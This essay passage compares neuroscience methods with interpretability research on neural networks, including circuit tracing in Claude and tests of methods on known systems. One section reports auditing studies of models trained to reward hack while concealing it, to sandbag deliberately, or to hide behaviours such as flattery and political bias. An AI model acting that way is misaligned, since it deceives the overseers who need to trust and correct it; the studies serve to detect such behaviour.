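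Liu raises a subtler problem with such comparisons. Modellers often adjust the unmeasured settings until the real wiring works, then reuse those settings for the rewired version, which puts the rewired version at a disadvantage. Liu tested a model of how flies learn to associate 60 smells with reward or punishment. With settings chosen to suit the real wiring, the real wiring scored 0.09 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a version with the outputs of different cell types mixed up. The gap was the same when each version had its own best settings. But when Liu allowed only settings that agreed with recordings from real flies, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower.

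Flies do learn, so the fault is presumably in the model. Other results held in all three comparisons. For example, learning was better when the dopamine neurons for reward and punishment kept their separate targets.

### A mechanism read from the weights

In an artificial network, all of these quantities are available. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles, and used the network's complete weights to work out how it detects those curves.

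The basic idea is to check for short lines that point in the right direction at each place along the curve. An arch rises on the left, is flat in the middle and falls on the right. A simplified arch detector could have these weights:

| Direction of line | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling | −1 | 0 | 1 |

An arch scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A straight, flat line scores 1, and an upside-down arch scores −1. With a threshold of 2, the unit responds only to the arch. The real detectors use many more positions and angles, and build on units that detect simpler curves.

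Cammarata and colleagues then tested their explanation by building a network without training it. They wrote a short program that set the weights of hundreds of units in five layers. The resulting curve detectors responded much like the learned ones to curves of many sizes and angles. This result supports the explanation more strongly than its plausibility alone, because a serious misunderstanding of the weights would probably have produced detectors that did not work.

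The researchers could interpret the weights only because they already knew what the units in earlier layers responded to. Without knowing that a unit detects rising lines, for example, they could not have told what a weight of 1 from it meant. This need for prior knowledge is a serious obstacle in language models, where most units respond to several unrelated things.

### Training a network to have few connections

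Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this obstacle by changing how they trained the model. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on computer code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so each unit could affect only a few others.

One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this was small enough to follow by hand. One early unit detects quotation marks, and another detects whether they are single or double. A later step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

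On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed only the few parts in a circuit, the model did much worse at the task, so the rest of the model had no equally good way to do it.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. Many of the remaining weights in sparse models could be explained individually. This was much rarer in ordinary models, where the same weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

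A model with fewer non-zero weights is easier to read, but it is worse at predicting text than a model of the same size with more of them. A larger sparse model can make up for this, but Gao's team estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. The team therefore also trained sparse models with "bridges" that translate their activations to and from those of an existing ordinary model. If this works well, researchers could use the sparse model to study the ordinary one without replacing it.

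### What a complete map rules out

A map is most useful for ruling things out. Three types of visual cell, LC6, LC15 and LPLC1, make flies jump. Minnick and colleagues found that each makes at most two synapses onto the giant fibre, so they probably trigger the jump through other neurons. Maps can also suggest new ideas. Kyllmann and Keesey describe how a connectome showed that a known type of visual cell, Dm3, has three subtypes that run in different directions across the eye's grid. Researchers predicted from their connections that the subtypes help to detect shapes and edges, and recordings later confirmed this.

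Signals in a brain can also travel outside the synapses, so the lack of a synaptic route between two neurons does not prove that neither affects the other. One unit in an artificial network can affect another only through a chain of non-zero weights, so a map of those weights shows every possible route. But in an ordinary language model, nearly every unit in one layer is connected to every unit in the next, so the complete map rules out almost no routes. The fly's wiring diagram rules out far more, though it gives connection strengths only roughly. A sparse artificial network has few routes, and its connection strengths are known exactly.

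A map usually leaves many possible routes and does not show which of them a behaviour depends on. In the model by Shiu and colleagues, a strong taste of sugar activated 455 neurons. The researchers found 47 that could each make MN9 fire on their own, but only 14 of these made a clear difference when silenced one at a time. They could not read this from the diagram and had to run the model. Even then, the model clearly identified only three of the five cell types that real flies are known to need for this response to sugar.

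## Experiments that silence, stimulate or alter parts

Interventions, such as silencing neurons one at a time in the model fly brain, give stronger evidence of causation than recordings do because the researcher decides when a part changes. Suppose a neuron always fires just before a mouse turns a wheel. The neuron might cause the turn, or another neuron might cause both. If researchers silence the neuron at random moments and the mouse turns the wheel as usual, the mouse does not need that neuron to turn it.

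Hu and colleagues propose principles for distinguishing four findings that are easy to confuse: that a part contains information, that the rest of the system uses that information, that the part matters because changing it changes behaviour, and that the part has a known role, meaning the operation it performs. An intervention can show that a part matters without showing its role. For example, removing a computer's power supply stops it from adding, even though the power supply doesn't perform the addition.

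### Lesions, electric currents and light

The oldest evidence of this kind comes from lesions, or damaged areas. Some people can no longer recognise faces after damage to the underside of the brain's temporal lobe, which includes a fold called the fusiform gyrus. But *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus* (Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues, 2014) notes that such damage often extends beyond that fold and into the fibres that connect it to other regions, which makes it hard to tell which part is needed to recognise faces.

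Electrodes placed by surgeons allow a more precise test. In *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012) studied a patient with electrodes over the right temporal lobe. They used brain scans and recordings to find places that responded to faces, then passed a current through those places. Faces looked distorted to the patient. They looked normal when the researchers only pretended to switch on the current, so he was not just reporting what he expected. They also looked normal when the current went to a nearby pair of electrodes that did not respond selectively to faces.

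In a later experiment, described in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, researchers stimulated three places in a patient's brain that responded selectively to faces. When they stimulated one of them, he said that one eye of a face "became someone else's", and he also saw a face when his own eyes were shut. Stimulating the other two, just a centimetre away, did not produce these effects. Recordings alone would have suggested that all three were involved.

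Electrical stimulation affects more than the place where the current enters. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that stimulating four face-selective regions in one patient, one region at a time, also reduced responses to faces in distant regions, including some on the other side of the brain. A face might therefore look distorted because of a disturbance far from the electrode.

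In animals, researchers can use optogenetics to choose which neurons to affect. They give those neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then excite or silence them with light, whereas an electric current affects all kinds of cells near the electrode. But the light can also change the activity of neurons that researchers didn't target, and Watkins de Jong (2023) observed that experimenters often don't record outside the lit area.

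### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers who study artificial networks use similar methods. Ablation removes a part, usually by setting its activation to zero. Steering strengthens or weakens a feature. Anthropic used it to make Claude keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Activation patching, which has no close equivalent in neuroscience, copies an activation from one run of a network into another to see whether the output changes accordingly.

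The first XOR network is small enough to patch by hand. Its output unit fires if h₁ − h₂ is at least 1.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both inputs on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both inputs on, with h₂ copied from the first run | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output changes to match the first run, so h₂ accounts for the difference between these two inputs. Copying h₁ would not change the output, because h₁ is 1 in both runs, but the network never fires without it. Ablation would reveal this because it tests whether the output depends on a part, whereas patching tests only whether the part accounts for the difference between two particular inputs.

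The choice of inputs can reverse the result. If we compare "one input on" with "no inputs on", h₂ is 0 in both runs, so h₁ accounts for the whole difference. Hu and colleagues point out that patching results in large networks can also depend on how researchers alter the input and score the output.

### Replacing Texas with California

The best-known interventions in a commercial language model come from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly continued with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

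Lindsey and colleagues first built a "replacement model" that was easier to interpret than Claude itself. Claude has attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and other layers that process the information at each position. The replacement model replaces the units in the second kind of layer with 30 million features. These resemble the features of a sparse autoencoder, but the researchers trained them to reproduce the layers' outputs from their inputs.

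For each prompt, the researchers kept Claude's own pattern of attention and added corrections wherever the replacement model's activations differed from Claude's. The direct influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

influence = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

A feature's total input is the sum of all the influences on it. The researchers drew the influences as a graph, removed those that contributed little to the answer, and grouped similar features by hand. The graph for the Dallas prompt contained the circuit that Amodei described, from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with "capital", to "Austin". It also contained a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

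This graph describes the replacement model, and Claude might work differently, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Claude output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Claude's output was not a capital.

They then swapped the middle step, Texas, for California. First they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, even though the text still mentioned Dallas. When the replacement was not a US state, its features sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

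| Finding | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | Look for it in the activations | "Texas" features are active |
| Information is used | Change it and see whether the answer follows | With "California" instead, the answer is "Sacramento" |
| A part matters | Suppress it | Without "Dallas", Claude names other capitals |
| A part has a known role | Predict what will change and what will not | Suppressing "Dallas" weakens "Texas" but not "say a capital" |

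The answer "Sacramento" is much better evidence than some other wrong answer would have been, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the state the researchers had put in.

Interventions can also show when a part affects the output. In one rhyming couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". In a related test, they suppressed both words and strengthened a feature for "green", which changed the final word only when they intervened at the line break. Claude had evidently selected possible rhymes in advance and built the line around one of them. The researchers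 found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined, so Claude may not always plan, or the replacement model may have missed some plans.

### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successful cases, and they think that even in these they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

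In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that their largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%. They also built one for a smaller, 18-layer language model. Without corrections, it gave the same most likely next word or word fragment as the original model in half of cases, on a test that left out the easiest predictions. The corrections make the outputs match exactly for a given prompt, but they have no interpretation of their own. One prompt used scrambled capitals to request malicious software. Corrections accounted for nearly everything at the scrambled words, and the researchers could not trace why Claude refused.

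The graphs also did not explain why the model attended to particular earlier words. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a language model will probably continue with "Sally". The graph for this prompt showed that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model had selected that word because it followed "Aunt". In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, presented a way to include attention in the graphs.

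Some of the interventions are weaker tests than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried an intervention at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Their method also holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output, such as "Sacramento". Overall, the replacement model predicted an intervention's effects fairly well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later.

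An example from arithmetic shows how rough the predictions can be. Claude correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have produced 92, from 6 and 6, but Claude answered 91. The features clearly affect the last digit, though this explanation of how they do so fits only one of the two results.

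### When the rest of the system reacts

Neuroscientists have known for longer that silencing one part can disturb others. Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard found an example in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When the researchers briefly silenced part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats did much worse, which suggested they needed it for the task. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Ölveczky then accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the region permanently. Ten days later, without any practice, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

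Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, looked for the reason by studying zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. A region called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which controls the timing of the song. When the researchers silenced Nif with the drug, the birds still sang, but the song broke down into variable sounds like those of a young bird just starting to learn. In other birds, the researchers destroyed Nif. When these birds began singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before.

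To see what happened in those two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours, and by the second day the song was back to normal. They also built a computer model of HVC as a chain of neurons, each setting off the next. Without the extra excitation from Nif, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, and the chain slowed down or stopped early. When the model neurons gradually adjusted their thresholds, the chain worked again. Real birds' songs were also slow or unfinished at first, before they recovered.

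Nif therefore matters to an adult bird's song without supplying information that the song needs. Otchy and colleagues call such a part "permissive", in contrast to an "instructive" part, which contributes to the computation. An experimenter who had only silenced Nif briefly could easily have mistaken it for an instructive part. The result also depends on the kind of intervention. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that 200-millisecond pulses of light on Nif's fibres in HVC altered HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds but did not disrupt the song of four singing birds.

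A recovered behaviour does not prove that the old mechanism has returned. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes an experiment in which researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in birds' HVC. The birds' songs were badly disrupted for one to three months and then became very similar to the originals, but some HVC activity remained abnormal.

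Language models can compensate for damage too. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads, the separate parts that make up an attention layer. Later parts of the model partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs. For example, if one part adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and a later part adds 1, the total is 4. If the later part adds 3 when the first is removed, the total falls only to 3. The ablation then lowers the score by 1 point instead of 3, which makes the first part look a third as important as it is.

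The model does this without learning, because its weights stay the same. The later parts respond differently because they receive different inputs. Part of the effect may come from a kind of feature that Lindsey and colleagues often saw in late layers, which makes a word less likely just when the model is about to produce it. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence. If ablating a part that favours "Austin" also weakens the feature that makes "Austin" less likely, the two effects will partly cancel out.

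Brief silencing made Nif look more important to song than it is, while self-repair makes parts of a language model look less important than they are. In both cases, researchers measure the part's contribution together with the rest of the system's reaction. They can separate the two in a language model by repeating the ablation while holding the later parts at their original activations, but they can't fix the activity of the rest of a finch's brain in this way.

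### Silencing two parts at once

When two parts can do the same job, removing only one may not reveal its role. In monkeys, stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus can trigger a quick eye movement. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion methods, reports that destroying one of these areas causes only temporary problems, while destroying both causes lasting ones. Someone who tested the areas separately and waited for the animals to recover might conclude that neither was needed.

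Combining interventions can also reveal how parts depend on one another. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, the activity of neurons on both sides of the premotor cortex predicted the movement. The two sides might have maintained this activity in several ways, each of which would produce a different result after a brief silencing.

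| How the two sides maintain the plan | After silencing one side | After silencing both |
|---|---|---|
| Each side works alone | The silenced side loses the plan | Both lose it |
| Each side needs the other | Both lose it | Both lose it |
| Either side can keep the plan and restore it in the other | The silenced side recovers the plan | Both lose it |

Li and colleagues used light to silence one side, and its activity quickly returned to the pattern it would otherwise have had. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence for the third arrangement, in which two linked and partly redundant halves support each other. Both experiments were needed, because silencing one side would have shown only that the plan was robust, without locating the backup, and silencing both would not have shown that either half could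 restore the other, only that the region mattered.

In an artificial network, a researcher can silence any combination of parts, restore the network exactly and try another. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of parts. The 30 million features in the replacement model for Claude form about 450 trillion pairs, and a backup may involve more than two parts, so researchers still need a good idea of which parts to silence together.

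## Tests of the methods on systems that are already understood

When researchers propose a mechanism for part of a brain or a language model, they usually have no correct answer to check it against. But they can test their methods on a system that people designed and already understand. If a method cannot recover the known design, its results on a brain deserve less trust.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that all the ones with faulty displays have damaged video cards. She is right that the display needs the card, but she still doesn't know how a computer works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording did the experiment on a simulated chip.

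### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An almost identical version ran Atari's game console. Enthusiasts had removed the casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced its 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. Their map was good enough to simulate the chip running real games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulation started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, though it ran too slowly for anyone to play them.

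Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction might add two numbers held in registers, small stores inside the chip. The circuit that adds them consists of one-bit adders. In the simplest of these, the sum digit is the XOR of the two inputs, and the carry digit is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Each adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this explanation.

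The first analysis used a program to sort some of the chip's transistors into types according to their connections. One type held a value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, and another mostly reversed signals. These roles are real, even though the chip has only one physical type of transistor. However, they fall far short of explaining how the chip processes instructions.

Next they damaged the chip. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

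| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 transistors that each mattered for a single game belong to general parts, such as an adder, which that game happened to need while starting up and the others did not. A neuroscientist might mistake some of them for transistors specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors whose removal stopped every game are no more informative, because removing almost any essential part would do that. Some of the 1,565 that seemed not to matter may also back one another up, which would hide the effect of removing just one. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* uses the chip study to question the common assumption that removing parts one at a time is enough to find out what each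 contributes.

To test for tuning, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike. They compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as a neuroscientist might test a neuron in the visual cortex. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five they examined had no direct role in setting brightness. The tuning probably arose because the chip did different work at different stages of the game, and the picture changed at the same time.

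They then looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs showed almost none, yet the group as a whole was far more coordinated than independent switches would be. This can happen with an XOR gate, for example. If its two inputs are random, its output is uncorrelated with either one, but the two inputs together determine it. Neuroscientists have also found weak correlations between pairs and strong coordination across groups in real neurons, and have hoped to learn from this pattern how neurons interact. In the chip, the pattern does not identify any of the logic gates.

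Averaging the activity in each region of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another, a method called Granger causality. It correctly linked the instruction decoder to the bits that record the chip's status. But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed how the accumulator, which holds the results of sums, influenced the registers.

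Their last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. Dimension reduction describes the activity of many parts as mixtures of a few shared signals:

activity of transistor i at time t ≈ wᵢ₁h₁(t) + wᵢ₂h₂(t) + … + wᵢ₆h₆(t)

Here h₁ to h₆ are the shared signals, and the weights give the amount of each in a transistor's activity. Jonas and Kording chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results. They compared the six with 25 signals they knew from the chip's design. Two of the six matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

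The methods did find some true things, such as the clock signal, and a neuroscientist would be right to be pleased at finding its equivalent in a brain. But nobody could work out from these results that the processor fetches, decodes and carries out instructions in a cycle, and several of the results were misleading. In Marr's terms, Jonas and Kording knew the physical realisation completely but learned very little about the procedure.

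### Is a chip a fair test?

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Critics pointed out that a brain may respond differently each time it meets the same situation, and has far more redundancy than a chip.

Jonas and Kording agree that we should be careful about generalising from chips to brains. However, most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of kinds of neurons. The chip is also deterministic and has far fewer parts, and researchers can do any experiment on it. A brain is also harder to study by damaging parts of it, because some of its parts are redundant.

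The methods suit a brain better than the chip in one respect. The chip is a general-purpose machine, and the instructions that make Donkey Kong different from Pitfall are stored outside it, in the game's own memory, so we should not expect to find either game in the transistors. A brain stores much of what it has learned in the same connections that do the processing, so damage can remove a specific ability, such as recognising faces. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether a brain can be summarised as a hierarchy of modules. If it cannot, a method's failure to recover the chip's hierarchy matters less.

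Jonas and Kording also applied their methods without any hypothesis about the chip, which few neuroscientists would do. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study failed for lack of a theory of which structures do which jobs, rather than for lack of data. Jonas and Kording largely accept the point. If they had pretended to know only that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. They would also have learned more from damaging transistors if the chip had been repeating the same sum. But someone has to think of the right hypothesis first, and the number of possible models of a brain is enormous. Jonas and Kording suspect that guessing and testing will work if the brain is simple, but may never succeed if it isn't.

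Their study is therefore a stronger argument against collecting data in the hope that an explanation will emerge than against any single method. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California, they were testing a specific sequence of steps and knew which answer would confirm it. Damaging transistors at random did not test a comparable prediction.

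### Networks built from known programs

Artificial networks are more comparable to brains than chips are. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already suggested studying networks whose connections, activity, learning rule and entire training history are known, to find out which measurements are needed to understand them. But complete records of a trained network do not include a correct explanation of how it works.

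*Tracr* (2023) presents a tool that translates a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers already know the program, so they can check whether a method recovers it from the network, though nobody expects to write a full language model this way.

*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to follow circuits that Tracr produced, which makes their weights more realistic than Tracr's own. One method tested on them, ACDC, tries removing the parts of a network one at a time and leaves out those that hardly affect the output. It found the true circuits much better than one rival method and about as well as another. Each of these models does a single job, whereas a language model does thousands with the same weights. Success on them is therefore only weak evidence that a method will work on a language model,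 though a method that fails on them will probably fail there too.

Even when a search finds a good circuit, researchers may pick a worse one. They usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which they measure by replacing every signal from outside the circuit, for instance with signals from another prompt, and seeing how far the output probabilities move from the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made pairs of equal-sized circuits by swapping parts of known circuits, on ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks in ordinary language models. They then checked how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts.

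With signals from other prompts as the replacement, the circuit with the worse answers got the better faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. With zeros as the replacement, this happened in 70% of pairs on one InterpBench task, and in those pairs the circuit with the better score matched the model's answers 55 percentage points less often than the other, on average.

Some disagreement is harmless. If a model gives answer A a probability of 51% and B 49%, a circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has almost the same probabilities but the opposite answer, while one that gives 90% and 10% has the same answer but very different probabilities. Such close cases cannot easily explain gaps of 55 points. Geng and colleagues think the replaced signals are part of the cause, because they put the circuit's parts in conditions that do not occur in the full model. When the researchers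 restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the better circuit ranked higher in 96. Their check on the answers also relied on replaced signals, so it is imperfect, but the known InterpBench circuits scored at least 97% on it.

### Finding a planted goal

Finding something hidden in a full-sized language model is harder. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is awarded, and to conceal this goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to measure how much looking inside a model helps, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. In a second blind exercise, *Auditing Games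 for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. They classified one model correctly, then two once they could also train the models.

Sheshadri and colleagues dealt with the shortage of teams by using an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh every time. They made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattering users and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator examined every version 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

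| What the investigator could use | Runs in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that wrote varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools got the model to produce more varied text, without using its activations. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the kind they suited best. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

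One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one version of the model, the investigator found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. Looking inside the model therefore helped, but the investigator did better with the tool that generated varied texts, finding the behaviour in 15 runs.

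These numbers depend on the investigator as well as the tool. When the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, the autoencoder turned up features for programming competitions, but the investigator didn't follow the lead, as a more capable one might have. The successful tools also go beyond what a chat window allows, since the best of them feeds the model raw text outside the usual conversation format. Still, investigators have so far gained more from asking better questions than from looking inside the model. If inside access were as valuable as Olah's list suggests, it should have clearly won at least some of these comparisons.

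### Two explanations of one network

A compiled model has a known correct explanation, which is the program someone wrote before compiling it. In an ordinary trained network, several explanations may fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that even a small network can have many incompatible circuits that each explain its behaviour.

Merging the two XOR networks shows how. One counts its inputs with h₁ (at least one on) and h₂ (both on). Call the other's first two units g₁ ("x₁ and not x₂") and g₂ ("x₂ and not x₁"). Put all four units in one network, whose output unit fires if

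h₁ − h₂ + g₁ + g₂ ≥ 1

With one input on, the total is 2. With both on or both off, it is 0. So the network computes XOR.

Without g₁ and g₂, the network still computes XOR, by counting its inputs. With h₁ and h₂ removed instead, it computes XOR by checking two separate cases. Both circuits have two units and get every answer right, so testing them in isolation gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Removing single units from the full network gives more information.

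| Unit removed | If the network counts | If it checks cases | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | XOR fails | XOR survives | XOR survives |
| h₂ | XOR fails | XOR survives | XOR fails |
| g₁ | XOR survives | XOR fails | XOR survives |
| g₂ | XOR survives | XOR fails | XOR survives |

The counting explanation predicts three of the four results, while the other explanation predicts only one. But the counting explanation is also incomplete, because the network still works without h₁. A correct account has to include all four units. Researchers who stop after finding one circuit that works will not know what they have left out.

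A circuit can also have more than one interpretation. Suppose a device's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. It computes "and" if high voltage stands for 1, but "or" if low voltage stands for 1. Which interpretation is useful depends on the rest of the system.

The problem also arises outside toy networks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study of transformers in which one popular method found markedly different circuits for the same behaviour when researchers paraphrased the prompts. The model may have several mechanisms for the behaviour, or the method may be picking up accidents of wording.

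### How hard is the search?

The merged XOR network has 16 possible combinations of its four units, and six of them compute XOR. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number of combinations alone doesn't make the search hopeless. A list of 300 names has even more possible orders, but a computer can alphabetize it almost instantly without trying them all.

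Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of circuit search are NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm solves every case. In one version, the goal is to find a circuit below a certain size that gives the same answer as the whole network for a single input. Requiring the circuit to match on every possible input makes the problem even harder. The search remains hard when it is limited to shallow networks, or when the circuit only has to be roughly as small as possible.

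Adolfi and colleagues also found easier questions that are still useful. One is to find a circuit that works and one unit it needs. A simple method is to remove units one after another until the behaviour breaks, then put the last one back. In the merged network, removing g₁ and g₂ does no harm, but then removing h₁ breaks the behaviour, so the search returns the counting circuit. If the search removes h₁ and h₂ first, it returns the circuit that checks cases. The search is quick, but the explanation it returns depends on the order of removal. Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC gives interesting results because it solves one of these easier problems. They think this also explains why its circuits often contain superfluous parts or fail on new inputs.

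A proof of this sort concerns the worst case. Assuming, as most experts do, that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, it rules out a fast method that works on every network. It does not show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. Programs routinely solve large practical examples of other NP-hard problems, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using such programs for some kinds of circuit search. Training might also produce networks whose structure makes them easier to analyse, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Nanda and colleagues found the formula for modular addition with a method that only had to work on their network.

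The proofs weaken the hope that faster computers will eventually make the search for ideal circuits routine. Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved a similar result about explaining cognitive systems by their circuits, and it holds even if researchers overcome every practical obstacle to observing them.

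### Is there a short description to find?

A search can also fail because there is no compact description to find. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, which researchers hardly understand even though they understand the code well.

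Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on compression. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No one has managed to reduce good play in Go to a short list of rules, and any list leaves out a great deal that would improve it. They think that recognising objects and using language are more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary detail. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No principle implies these facts, so a system has to store them to use them. At the time, researchers could not readily shrink a photograph-classifying network below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the shrunken networks were no easier to interpret.

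Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them. Lillicrap and Kording argue that this approach may not work for brains, since each neuron may be unique and may carry traces of an animal's whole life. They conclude that the best available explanation of a trained network is its architecture, goal, learning rule and data, and they recommend that neuroscientists study how the brain learns. The instructions the brain starts with must be fairly short, because human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits. That is less than a tenth of a bit for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so genes cannot list the connections one by one.

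The compact mechanisms found since then are consistent with this, because addition modulo 113 and curves both have short descriptions. Lillicrap and Kording expected compact explanations for simple tasks, such as steadying our eyes by reflex when we move our heads. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that networks usually become less complex inside when they move from memorising to generalising. Training can therefore find a short description where one exists, but it cannot create one for material that has none, such as facts about balloons.

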